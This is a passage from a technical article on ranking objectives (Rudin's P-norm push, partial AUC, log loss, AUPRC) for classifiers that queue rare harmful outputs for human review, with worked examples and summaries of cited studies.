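Either swap reduces the number of correctly ordered pairs from 11 to 10 out of 16, so total AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.63. At p = 4, the swap at the bottom adds 1 to the objective and the swap at the top adds 65.

Her next example shows that p can change which ranking is better. Ranking 1 orders seven positives and seven negatives as P P N N N N N P P P P P N N, and Ranking 2 is its exact reverse. Someone who reads only the top two items finds two positives with Ranking 1 and none with Ranking 2. But Ranking 2 has the higher total AUC, because it orders 25 of the 49 positive-negative pairs correctly, while Ranking 1 orders 24 correctly.

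| p | Objective for Ranking 1 (lower is better) | Objective for Ranking 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 125 | 118 |
| 3 | 625 | 726 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 4,882 |

Ranking 1 has five negatives of height 5. Ranking 2 has two negatives of height 7 at the top and five of height 2. At p = 3, the two at the top contribute 686 of Ranking 2's total penalty of 726, and Ranking 1 becomes the better ranking with a total of 625.

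### From counts to a smooth loss

Heights are whole numbers that jump when two outputs change places, so small changes in the scores usually leave them unchanged. Rudin therefore replaces each 0 or 1 in the count with a convex loss that is never smaller:

Rₚ,loss = Σₖ ( Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ) − f(bₖ)) )ᵖ

Rudin mainly uses the exponential loss, e⁻ᶻ, where z is the harmful output's score minus the benign output's score. The loss is 1 for a tie, 0.14 when the harmful output leads by two points, and 7.4 when it trails by two. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the objective is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

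Replacing the count of mistakes with the exponential loss weakens the emphasis on the top. With this loss and p = 4, Rudin reports values of 17,160 for the original eight-item ranking, 72,289 after the swap at the bottom and 130,515 after the swap at the top. The bottom swap adds about half as much as the top swap, compared with one sixty-fifth when mistakes are counted.

The reason is that the exponential loss allows the objective to be written as a product:

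( Σᵢ e^(−f(xᵢ)) )ᵖ × Σₖ e^(p·f(bₖ))

The highest-scored benign outputs dominate the sum on the right, as intended, but the lowest-scored harmful outputs dominate the sum on the left. A harmful output that the classifier fails to recognize can therefore strongly influence training, even if no available change to the classifier would bring that output into the review queue.

The effect of a given p also depends on the loss, so a value that worked with one loss may not suit another. Ranking 1 overtakes Ranking 2 between p = 2 and p = 3 with a count of mistakes, between 3 and 4 with the exponential loss, and between 6 and 7 with the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

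### The training algorithm

Rudin minimizes the exponential version by *boosting*, which builds a scoring function by combining many simple ones. Each simple function, or *weak ranker*, gives every output a value from 0 to 1. It may be a single feature. The final score is a weighted sum of these values, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with all coefficients at zero and give every pair of one harmful and one benign output the same weight.
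2. For each benign output, add up the weights of its pairs. Multiply the weight of each of those pairs by this total raised to the power p − 1.
3. Choose the weak ranker that best separates harmful from benign outputs under the adjusted weights.
4. Find the change in that ranker's coefficient that makes the objective as small as possible, and apply it.
5. Go back to the unadjusted weights, raise those of pairs that the change ordered wrongly and lower those of pairs it ordered correctly. Rescale them and return to step 2.

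At p = 1, the multiplier in step 2 is 1, and the procedure is RankBoost, an earlier algorithm by Freund and colleagues. At p = 4, if a benign output's pairs have twice the total weight of another's, the multiplier for its pairs is eight times as large. The procedure then chooses the next weak ranker mainly for its effect on benign outputs that rank above many harmful ones.

Rudin's implementation stores a row for every pair, so one day of the running example would need about 100 million rows. She says she did not optimize it for very large datasets. *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022) compares her algorithm with methods that use a small random batch of examples at each step, using each to train a linear scoring function at p = 4. On the public dataset covtype, Rudin's algorithm took 6,044 seconds, while the paper's own method took under 5 seconds and reached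 a lower test loss (0.516 against 0.778). The running time is a weakness of the original algorithm, so developers can still use the objective on large datasets with a faster one.

### The push on classifiers A and B

To compare classifiers on a whole day's traffic, it helps to write the objective in terms of the ROC curve. If a benign output sits at a false-positive rate of u, the share of harmful outputs below it is 1 − TPR(u). Raising this share to the power p and averaging over all benign outputs gives

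push(p) = ∫₀¹ (1 − TPR(u))ᵖ du

Rudin's theoretical analysis uses the p-th root of this quantity, but taking the root does not change which classifier is better. At p = 1, the quantity equals 1 − total AUC.

Classifier A puts about 57 harmful outputs in the queue of 1,000 but has the lower total AUC, while B puts about 5 there. The table gives the push for each, along with the share of the total that comes from false-positive rates up to 0.1%, roughly the range that reviewers see:

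| p | Push for A (lower is better) | Push for B (lower is better) | Share of A's total from the top 0.1% | Share of B's total from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.073 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 6% | 5% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.00036 | nearly 100% | 83% |

A scores better from p = 3 on, and it is the right choice for these reviewers. But at p = 4, about 95% of B's total comes from benign outputs outside the queue. B scores badly mainly because its harmful outputs are spread through the top 10% of the ranking, where roughly 99,000 benign outputs each rank above some of the harmful ones.

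The penalty for a benign output depends on its height, the number of harmful outputs ranked below it, so its rank matters only indirectly. B's 1,000th benign output has a height of 95, so at p = 4 its penalty is 81% of the maximum. Its 50,000th benign output has a height of about 50 and a penalty of about 6% of the maximum. In A, the benign outputs just after the 1,000th have a height of 40 and a penalty of less than 3% of the maximum, but nearly a million more benign outputs follow.

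For this reason, no single value of p corresponds to a given review budget. Half of A's total comes from the top 0.1% at p = 7, but for B the same share requires a p of about 35. Matching p to a budget of 1,000 reviews would require a different value for each classifier, and that value would change during training.

The mismatch can lead a team to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose classifier C puts 1,000 benign outputs first and all 100 harmful outputs directly after them. Reviewers who read the top 1,000 outputs each day find no harmful ones. C's push is 0.001 at every p, because a thousandth of the benign outputs have the maximum height and the rest have a height of 0. That is lower, and so better, than A's push at every whole-number p up to 5, although reviewers using A find 57 harmful outputs a day. But with C, 100 more reviews a day would find every harmful output, so its low push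 is reasonable for a team whose review budget might grow by a tenth.

Taking p to infinity does not solve the problem. Under both A and B, the highest-scored benign output usually has all 100 harmful outputs below it, so the limit barely distinguishes the two.

### Gradual weights and cut-offs

Partial AUC avoids this mismatch because its limit, β, is a position in the ranking. With β at 0.001, C scores 0 and A scores 0.30 after division by β. *FairPOT* (2025), a paper on fairness in ranking, defines the limit as a top percentage of all outputs and describes this as easier to choose in practice than a false-positive rate. A manager who can review 1,000 of 1,000,000 outputs can calculate that percentage as 0.1%, but no similar calculation gives p.

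The push is more useful than partial AUC for training. If a harmful output moves from the 5,000th place to the 2,000th, partial AUC at β = 0.001 does not change, but the push improves because the heights of about 3,000 benign outputs each fall by one. The push therefore still gives useful feedback when a classifier starts with few harmful outputs in the queue. The drawback is that training may optimize parts of the ranking that reviewers will never reach.

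The two methods can differ less in training than their definitions suggest. *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (Yang, 2022) describes a way to train for partial AUC that replaces the selection of top-ranked benign outputs, which is not differentiable, with weights that rise exponentially with each benign output's loss, at a rate set by λ. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the worst pairs, and a large one gives something close to a plain average. This makes the cut-off gradual, and λ has no simple relation to a review budget either.

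Gradual weights can also depend on rank. In *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021) describe a family of measures that give each harmful output a credit based on its rank among *all* outputs. If u is the share of outputs ranked at or below it, a credit of u gives a measure equivalent to total AUC. A credit of u when u is above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise, gives a form of partial AUC. A credit of u^q emphasizes the top more smoothly. They relate the u^q measure to Rudin's push but note that she ranks one class against the other.

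When harmful outputs are this rare, an output's rank among all outputs depends almost entirely on the benign ones, so a given q has about the same effect for every classifier. At the thousandth place in a million, u is 0.999, and a q of about 693 gives a harmful output half the credit it would get in first place. At the ten-thousandth place, it gets about 0.1% of first-place credit. An operator could choose q based on the review budget, but such a high power would make it difficult to train a classifier that initially ranks harmful outputs far down the list.

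Anyone who implements the push should also check which class the outer sum covers. Rudin describes a variant that exchanges the classes, so that it penalizes harmful outputs at the *bottom* of the ranking, based on the number of benign outputs above each one. At p = 4, with everything converted to shares, the variant gives 0.080 for A and 0.011 for B, so it strongly favors B, the classifier with the worse queue. Yang's survey presents this variant as the p-norm push and adds that exchanging the sums gives another version, as in the original paper.

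### Rudin's three experiments

Rudin trained her algorithm at six values of p on three public datasets, for 100 rounds each time. MAGIC contains 19,020 simulated telescope signals, and the task is to tell gamma rays from other particles. She trained on 1,000 signals and tested on the rest, in a single run. Ionosphere has 351 radar returns to classify as good or bad. Housing has 506 districts in the Boston area, and the task is to identify the 35 that border the Charles River from their other features. For ionosphere and housing, she split the data into three parts, tested on each in turn and reported the average.

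The table gives total AUC and two top-weighted measures on the test data. One is the push at p = 16, calculated from counts of mistakes. The other sums 1/rank over the positives, so a positive in first place adds 1 and a positive in tenth place adds 0.1. Rudin removed factors of ten from some rows, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and measure | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 8 | p = 16 | p = 64 |
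|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, total AUC (higher is better) | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| MAGIC, push at 16 (lower is better) | 6.82 | 4.72 | 3.05 | 1.97 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| MAGIC, sum of 1/rank (higher is better) | 8.10 | 8.52 | 8.69 | 9.67 | 9.75 | 9.77 |
| Ionosphere, total AUC | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.634 |
| Ionosphere, push at 16 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
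| Ionosphere, sum of 1/rank | 2.97 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.58 | 3.66 |
| Housing, total AUC | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.733 |
| Housing, push at 16 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Housing, sum of 1/rank | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.602 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.601 |

On the MAGIC and ionosphere datasets, both top-weighted measures improve steadily as p rises, while total AUC ends lower than it started. Rudin expected this and accepts a lower total AUC in exchange for better ranking near the top of the list. The loss is small on MAGIC, where raising p from 1 to 64 lowers total AUC by less than 0.01.

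Housing is the closest of the three datasets to the problem of rare harms, and its results are less consistent. Training at p = 64 does worse than training at p = 16 on both top-weighted measures in the table. It also does worse on the push at p = 8 and on discounted cumulative gain, a search-engine measure that gives less credit to relevant items further down the list. Training for a particular p doesn't reliably give the best test result at that p either. On the test data, the classifier trained at p = 4 does 3.5% worse on the push at p = 4 than the classifier trained at p = 1.

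Each housing test set has only about 12 positives, which is probably too few to measure the effect of a high power well. When a negative ranked above all 12 drops below one of them, its penalty at p = 16 falls by three quarters. The sum of 1/rank falls by 0.025 between p = 16 and p = 64, less than the 0.033 it would fall if one positive in each test set slipped from fifth place to sixth. Rudin gives no error bars, and the decline could be due to overfitting to a few high-scored negatives or to chance.

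Positives make up about 65% of the MAGIC dataset, 64% of ionosphere and 7% of housing, and Rudin did not report recall at a fixed review budget for any of them. Her experiments show that raising p shifts accuracy toward the top of the ranking, but they don't show how much a review team would gain when only 0.01% of outputs are harmful.

Rudin also says that raising p sometimes hardly changes the ROC curve. If the classifier is too simple, none of the rankings it can produce is much better at the top than the others. If it is flexible enough to rank the training data almost perfectly, nearly every height is already zero, so raising p makes little difference. She found the largest effects between these extremes. A large neural network can often fit its training data almost perfectly, so developers who train one should check whether p changes anything before spending time tuning it.

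In one application she cites, Ji and colleagues (2006) identified names in Chinese text by ranking candidates with a low p, keeping those above a cutoff, and ranking these again with a higher p. A monitoring team could similarly use a broad classifier to remove most benign outputs and a second one to rank the rest.

### Why a larger p needs more data

Rudin proves a bound on how far the push on new data can exceed the push measured in training. In this result the push is the average described above with the p-th root taken, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the training measurement also counts a pair as a mistake if the harmful output leads by less than a chosen margin. For K benign and I harmful training examples, the probability that any available scoring function exceeds its training value by ε or more is at most

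2N × ( exp[−2(ε/4)²ᵖ K] + exp[−ε²I/8 + ln K] )

N measures how varied the available scoring functions are. The power p appears only in the term that depends mainly on benign examples. With ε = 0.1, that term (before multiplying by 2N) falls below 1% at about 3,700 benign examples for p = 1, 5.9 million for p = 2 and 9.4 billion for p = 3.

These numbers are far too pessimistic. Rudin gives a second bound that grows more slowly when even the best available scoring function makes substantial errors. For example, if the lowest achievable push at p = 4 were 0.5, about 236,000 benign examples would be enough for the same term. The improvement is smaller for better classifiers because their push is lower.

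The other term does not depend on p, but it can be the harder one to satisfy when harms are rare. With a million benign examples and the same ε, it requires about 15,000 harmful ones, which would take the service in the running example 150 days to produce. Both bounds guarantee that a given amount of data is enough, but training may succeed with much less.

A larger p needs more data because most of the objective then comes from a small part of the traffic, which a training set may miss. Rudin illustrates this with outputs described by a single number, x. Her example works for any small share of unusual cases, here set at 0.1%:

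| Value of x | Kind of output | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | harmful | 0.05% |
| −1 to 0 | benign | 49.95% |
| 0 to 1 | harmful | 49.95% |
| 1 to 2 | benign | 0.05% |

Only two classifiers are available. The rising classifier gives higher scores to larger x, and the falling classifier gives higher scores to smaller x. A training set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no example from either rare group, and in that case the rising classifier ranks it perfectly.

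On the full traffic, the rising classifier ranks the rare benign group above every harmful output, so its highest-scored benign output has the largest possible height. The falling classifier ranks the rare harmful group first and is slightly better in the limit of infinite p, even though its total AUC is 0.002 and the rising classifier's is 0.998. A developer training for that limit would usually pick the rising classifier, which is worse in that limit, because the 500 examples contain none of the rare outputs that determine the result there but hardly affect total AUC.

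The same example shows how large p may have to be before the push reflects a small review budget. Reviewers who read the top 0.05% of outputs would find only harmful outputs with the falling classifier and only benign ones with the rising classifier. Yet the push remains lower for the rising classifier until p reaches about 6,900.

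## Does training for the top of the list beat training an ordinary classifier?

An ordinary classifier learns to estimate the probability that each output is harmful. If its estimates were exact, sorting by them would give the best possible review queue, and training for partial AUC or the P-norm push could not improve on it. Those objectives can help only when errors in the estimates worsen the top of the ranking.

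### The case for ordinary training

Sorting outputs by their true probability of harm gives the highest expected recall at every review budget. Suppose the queue includes an output with a 2% chance of being harmful and leaves out one with a 5% chance. Swapping the two raises the expected number of harmful outputs found by 0.03. Once the queue holds the outputs with the highest probabilities, no swap can raise that number further.

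The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests, gives the same answer for false-positive rates. Of all rules that flag a given share of benign outputs, the one with the highest recall flags those with the largest *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common an output is among harmful outputs than among benign ones. By Bayes' rule,

likelihood ratio = η / (1 − η) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

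where η is the probability of harm given everything the classifier can see. The ratio rises with η, so sorting by either gives the same order. No other ranking has higher recall at any false-positive rate. The same ranking is therefore best for total AUC, for partial AUC at every β and for the push at every p.

Ordinary training estimates η. Most classifiers minimize *log loss*, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The expected log loss is lowest only when the estimate equals the true probability, and a loss with this property is called *strictly proper*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing any strictly proper loss produces the best ranking.

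Good estimates also give a good ranking, as *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) explains. If a classifier puts two outputs in the wrong order, the gap between their true probabilities is at most the sum of the errors in the two estimates. Averaged over all pairs, this means that total AUC falls short of its best value by at most

average error / [prevalence × (1 − prevalence)].

The guarantee is weak when harms are rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the average error must be below one in a million to ensure that total AUC is within 0.01 of the best value. A classifier that gives every output a 0.01% chance of being harmful has an average error of at most 0.02%, but its review queue is in random order.

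### When the choice of loss matters

A model with too few features, or too simple a form, cannot reproduce η and has to settle for an imperfect ranking. Take classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison and add a classifier D, which spreads all 100 harmful outputs evenly through its 5,000 highest-scored outputs. Assume that each classifier's estimates match the true share of harmful outputs in each stretch of its ranking:

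| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in a queue of 1,000 | 57 | 5 | 20 |
| Log loss over one day (lower is better) | 676 | 817 | 490 |
| Total AUC | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| Partial AUC up to 0.001, divided by β | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

If a model could produce only A or B, training with log loss would select A, which is better for these reviewers, while training for total AUC would select B. An ordinary classifier trained with log loss can therefore do better at the top of the list than one trained for total AUC. An experiment whose only baseline is total AUC training does not show that a top-weighted objective beats ordinary training.

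If D were also available, minimizing log loss would select D, and reviewers would find 20 harms a day instead of 57. Maximizing partial AUC at the review budget would select A, as would the push with any whole-number p of 7 or more. But these objectives would not conflict for a model that could combine the information behind A and D, because its best ranking would find at least as many harms as A and its log loss would be lower than that of either model.

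Log loss does well on A and B because it already gives more weight to high-scored benign outputs. Each training step pushes a benign output's score down with a force equal to its estimated probability of harm. In A, the 1,000 benign outputs at the top have estimates of about 5.7% each, for a total force of 57, and the other 998,900 add 40. So about 59% of the force comes from a thousandth of the benign outputs.

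Other proper losses weight errors differently. *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) describes each proper loss by the weight it gives to different misclassification costs. The differences are large when harms are rare. Suppose a classifier's estimate for one output is twice the true probability. Squared error penalizes this mistake about a million times as much when the true probability is 10% as when it is 0.01%. The factor is about 1,200 under log loss and 40 under the exponential loss used in boosting. Since about a thousand outputs lie outside the queue for each one inside it, training with the exponential loss can easily fit most of the traffic at the expense of the top.

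Menon and Williamson also prove that if one calibrated classifier's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, the first classifier does better on every proper loss. So the choice of proper loss can change which of two calibrated classifiers does better only if their ROC curves cross.

Rudin's finding that the push matters most for models of intermediate flexibility is consistent with this. Lack of data is a less clear argument for top-weighted training, because too few examples can keep an ordinary classifier far from η, but a top-weighted objective needs even more examples.

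### A classification loss that matches the push

Ertekin and Rudin (2011), in *On Equivalence Relationships Between Classification and Ranking Algorithms*, show that one can train for the P-norm push without comparing any pairs of outputs. Their method, P-Classification, minimizes

Σᵢ e^(−f(xᵢ)) + (1/p) Σₖ e^(p·f(bₖ))

in the same notation as the push. At p = 1 this is the loss of AdaBoost, a standard boosting classifier. For a day's traffic the sum has a million terms, one per output, while the push compares about 100 million pairs.

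To see why the two objectives agree, write H for the sum over harmful outputs and N for Σₖ e^(p·f(bₖ)). The exponential version of the push equals Hᵖ × N. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the ranking nor this product, but it does change the balance between the two parts of the classification loss. With the best constant, that loss equals

(1 + 1/p) × (Hᵖ × N)^(1/(p+1))

so whatever minimizes it also minimizes the push. Ertekin and Rudin report that this route reaches solutions of the same quality about ten times faster. It also yields probability estimates, which the push alone does not.

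The same reasoning applies to the common practice of weighting one class more heavily because harmful examples are rare. Ertekin and Rudin prove that if AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every benign example by any constant, its solution still minimizes the objective of RankBoost, the p = 1 case of the push. Reweighting the classes changes where a threshold should go but does not move benign outputs down from the top of the list. Raising p does, because it gives high-scored benign outputs more weight than other benign outputs.

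These results require a score that is a weighted sum of features, including a constant feature, and a loss that reaches its minimum. If a model can separate the training data perfectly, as large neural networks often can, training can keep lowering the exponential loss by enlarging the scores, so no minimum exists and the proof does not apply.

*Logistic regression*, the standard way to fit a weighted sum of features by minimizing log loss, has no equivalent ranking method of this kind, and experiments by Ertekin and Rudin suggest that none of the expected form can exist. But it does have a close connection to the push when harms are rare. Rescale the scores in P-Classification by setting g = (p + 1) × f. As p grows, the loss approaches, apart from constants,

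−Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + Σₖ e^(g(bₖ)).

Logistic regression minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−g(xᵢ))) + Σₖ log(1 + e^(g(bₖ))).

When every estimated probability of harm is small, the two expressions are nearly the same. At an estimate of 6%, about the share of harmful outputs in A's queue, the penalties for a benign output differ by 3%. Ordinary logistic regression therefore acts much like the exponential push with a very large p when the model is simple and its estimates all stay low. The two differ when the estimate is close to 100%. At 99%, a benign output adds 4.6 to the logistic loss and 99 to the other.

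This also limits what Rudin's experiments show. Her baseline was p = 1, which by the equivalence amounts to AdaBoost. Raising p improved on the exponential loss, but logistic regression might have achieved part of the same gains.

In *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking*, Menon and Williamson (2014) ask which scoring function is best for more general ranking objectives when the true probabilities are known. The answer is complicated in general, but they show that minimizing the push objective is equivalent to minimizing a suitable loss for estimating probabilities. In their 2016 paper, they use this equivalence to design new proper losses that emphasize the top of the list, and they report results comparable to those of the push.

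### What each algorithm learns from

Logistic regression can be trained by computing a gradient for each output in a small random batch, then repeating with another batch. Partial AUC is harder to train for because the benign outputs that count toward it change as the scores change.

Narasimhan and Agarwal use a *cutting-plane* method, which starts with an easy version of the problem. At each step it finds the ordering of the training examples whose constraint the current model violates most, adds that constraint and solves again. If the range starts at a false-positive rate of 0, only the highest-scored share β of benign examples affects the new constraint. With β at 0.001 and a day's traffic as training data, that is about 1,000 benign outputs. But the algorithm must score all million outputs at every step to find them, and it works only for linear and closely related models.

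A small random batch avoids that problem but rarely contains the examples needed. A batch of 64 benign outputs has only a 6% chance of including one from the top 0.1%. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) presents a method that uses random samples of any size and can train deep networks. It writes the objective as a difference between two sums of the largest losses, smooths both sums and estimates the gradient from the samples. The samples can include any benign output, but the objective still counts only those in the chosen range. The method's guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the error tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of steps by roughly 64.

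*Infinite push* trains against only the highest-scored benign example. Narasimhan and Agarwal point out that this amounts to maximizing partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 1/n, where n is the number of benign examples. *TopPush* also compares every harmful example with that one benign example, but it is faster because its computation grows with the number of examples, whereas the original infinite push works with pairs.

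Training a classifier to rank harmful outputs above every benign one can fail because the objective depends on the single highest-scoring benign output. In *The risk of trivial solutions in bipartite top ranking*, Menon proves that for some noisy data, the best solution to such an objective is to give every output the same score. He proposes a modified objective that avoids this.

For example, suppose classifier A's features can only distinguish its top group, with 60 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs, from everything else. TopPush sets how many points, s, to add to the top group's scores. With the hinge loss, each harmful output's loss is 1 minus its lead over the highest-scored benign output, or 0 if the lead exceeds 1. The 60 harmful outputs in the top group tie with that benign output, so each has a loss of 1. The other 40 trail it by s, so each has a loss of 1 + s. The average loss is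 1 + 0.4s, which is lowest when s is 0. Training therefore gives all million outputs the same score, and reviewers find one harm every ten days instead of 57 a day. Training with log loss would separate the two groups.

Partial AUC training with the hinge loss and β = 0.001 fails in the same way here, because the 1,000 benign outputs it counts are all in the top group. It separates the groups only if β is large enough to include more than about 1,670 benign outputs. A developer should therefore try training with a β larger than the review budget, even though the β used to measure the result should match the budget.

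*Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* presents *SOX*, a fast alternative to Rudin's boosting algorithm for the P-norm push. All benign examples can affect the update, but those that outrank many harmful ones get the most weight. That weight depends on a smoothed version of the benign output's height, raised to the power p − 1. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of height, and raising that estimate to a power turns the noise into a systematic error. If the true smoothed height is 0.5 but half the batches give 0.3 and half give 0.7, then at p = 4 the average weight is 48% too high.

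SOX reduces this error by storing a running estimate for each benign example:

new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × batch estimate

where γ is between 0 and 1. It updates only the examples in the current batch. A day's traffic would require 999,900 stored numbers, which is a small cost compared with 100 million pairs. On a public dataset called ijcnn1, SOX reached a test loss of 0.128 in about 4 seconds. A version that used each batch estimate directly reached 0.202 in the same time. Both minimize the same objective, so the test shows that SOX is a better way to train the push, but it does not compare the push with ordinary training.

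### What head-to-head tests have found

*RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a study of landmines in Colombia, does compare models trained with and without a push. The researchers divided 15 municipalities in Antioquia into cells of 500 by 500 meters and predicted which cells contained mines; 1.6% did. As in a review queue, demining teams would visit the highest-scored cells first. The researchers tested the models on one municipality at a time, after training them on the other 14.

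The baselines were logistic regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees (LightGBM) and a small neural network. For most of these models, the pushed version minimized log loss plus a ranking penalty, with p = 2 for logistic regression and p = 4 for the others. The researchers also pushed a neural network trained with *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which penalizes a model for relying on rules that work only in some places. The table gives average results, including precision–recall area (AUPRC), the area under the plot of precision against recall:

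| Model | Total AUC, ordinary | Total AUC, pushed | AUPRC, ordinary | AUPRC, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Random forest | 0.836 | 0.851 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| LightGBM | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.220 | 0.272 |
| Neural network | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Neural network with IRM | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.317 | 0.300 |

The push raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the four baselines and barely changed the random forest, but it made the best model worse on both measures. Changing how the neural network handled differences between places helped more than the push did, raising AUPRC from 0.277 to 0.317.

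These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of AUPRC across municipalities, which was between 0.12 and 0.24. Dulce Rubio and colleagues do not report how much the difference between pushed and ordinary versions varied, so it is unclear whether the gains are reliable. Within one municipality, average height equals the number of mined cells × (1 − total AUC), so it gives no extra weight to the top of the list, although they present it as a measure that focuses there.

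The study is also an imperfect test of Rudin's objective. Its printed formula raises the loss for each pair of mined and mine-free cells to the power p, averages over the mined cells, takes the p-th root, and then averages over the mine-free cells. Rudin instead adds up the losses for each mine-free cell before applying the power. As a result, the printed formula gives extra weight to the lowest-scored mined cells, while Rudin's gives it to the highest-scored mine-free cells. The results are therefore better evidence about adding a ranking penalty than about pushing down false alarms.

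Narasimhan and Agarwal found that their method usually achieved a higher partial AUC than training for total AUC did, on a range of real and benchmark datasets. This doesn't settle how the method compares with training on log loss, as the example of classifiers A and B shows. Gao's exploratory run on an AI monitor gave mixed results.

None of these experiments measured recall at a fixed review budget with harms as rare as 0.01%. Because the evidence is mixed, log loss is the sensible starting point, particularly for a flexible model with plenty of data. A developer who suspects that the model is less accurate at the top of the ranking in exchange for accuracy elsewhere can continue training it with partial AUC or the push, and keep the new version only if it puts more harmful outputs in the top thousand on data that wasn't used to train either version.

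## Is precision–recall area a better measure when harms are rare?

Researchers who work with rare positives often report precision–recall area (AUPRC) instead of total AUC, and many think it the better measure. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each harmful output and averages these values:

AUPRC = (1/I) × Σᵢ i / rᵢ

Here I is the number of harmful outputs and rᵢ is the place of the i-th harmful output in the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1. Random scores give about the prevalence, or 0.0001 in the running example. The four invented classifiers from earlier sections compare as follows:

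| Classifier | Position of the harmful outputs | Harms in a queue of 1,000 | Total AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 among the first 1,000 benign outputs, 40 far below | 57 | 0.80 | 0.034 |
| B | 5 among the first 1,000 benign outputs, 90 more in the top tenth | 5 | 0.93 | 0.0013 |
| C | all 100 directly after the first 1,000 benign outputs | 0 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| D | all 100 spread evenly through the top 5,000 places | 20 | 0.998 | 0.020 |

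A is the best of the four for these reviewers but has the lowest total AUC. AUPRC correctly ranks A above B and D, but it ranks C first, although C's queue contains no harmful outputs. The AUPRC values also look alarmingly low to anyone used to total AUC, even though A's 0.034 is about 340 times what random scores would give.

### Where the advice comes from

Davis and Goadrich (2006), the source researchers cite most often, argue in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that when negatives far outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier in the running example has found 60 harms, and its false positives grow from 1,000 to 10,000. The false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, which moves the point on the ROC plot by less than a hundredth of the plot's width, but precision drops from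 5.7% to 0.6%. On a cancer-detection dataset in the paper, two algorithms look similar and nearly optimal on the ROC plot, while the precision–recall plot shows that one is clearly better and that there is a lot of room for improvement.

This argument is about which curve to look at. Davis and Goadrich also show that, on a given dataset, each point with recall above zero on either the ROC or the precision–recall curve corresponds to a point on the other with the same counts of true and false positives and negatives. One classifier's precision–recall curve lies above another's throughout exactly when its ROC curve does, so the two areas can rank the classifiers differently only if the curves cross. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first of two rankings has a lower total AUC (0.813 against 0.875) but a far higher AUPRC (0.514 against 0.038), because it places more than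 half of the positives very high.

They also warn against joining distant points on a precision–recall plot with straight lines, because precision does not change linearly between them. In one case, straight lines give an area of 0.50 when the correct value is 0.031. For classifier A, they would give 0.045 instead of 0.034.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, support the advice with simulations. One of their classifiers finds 500 of 1,000 positives at a threshold that also flags 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same threshold flags 1,600 of them. The point on the ROC plot doesn't move, but precision falls from about 75% to about 25%. They object that people see a low false-positive rate and wrongly infer that most flags are correct.

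They then retested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, using 111 known genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest total AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower total AUC, 0.772, but the highest AUPRC, 0.106, because it did better among the highest-scored candidates.

Recent papers still give this advice. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) write that total AUC can be deceptive when classes are severely imbalanced, for the reason Davis and Goadrich gave, and that the precision–recall curve is often more informative. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) make the same point about false positives but decline to name a best metric.

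All of this is a good reason to look at precision. Many papers now go further and conclude that the classifier with the higher AUPRC is better whenever positives are rare, which doesn't follow. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. Davis and Goadrich are the most common citation, with 144, although they never say that the area under the precision–recall curve should replace total AUC.

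### Both areas as averages of the false-positive rate

The first theorem that McDermott and colleagues prove puts the two measures in the same form. Set the threshold at each harmful output's score in turn, and record the false-positive rate and the share of all outputs flagged. Then

total AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share flagged)

The second line also uses Bayes' rule. One minus precision is the share of flagged outputs that are benign, which equals the false-positive rate times (1 − prevalence), divided by the share of all outputs that are flagged.

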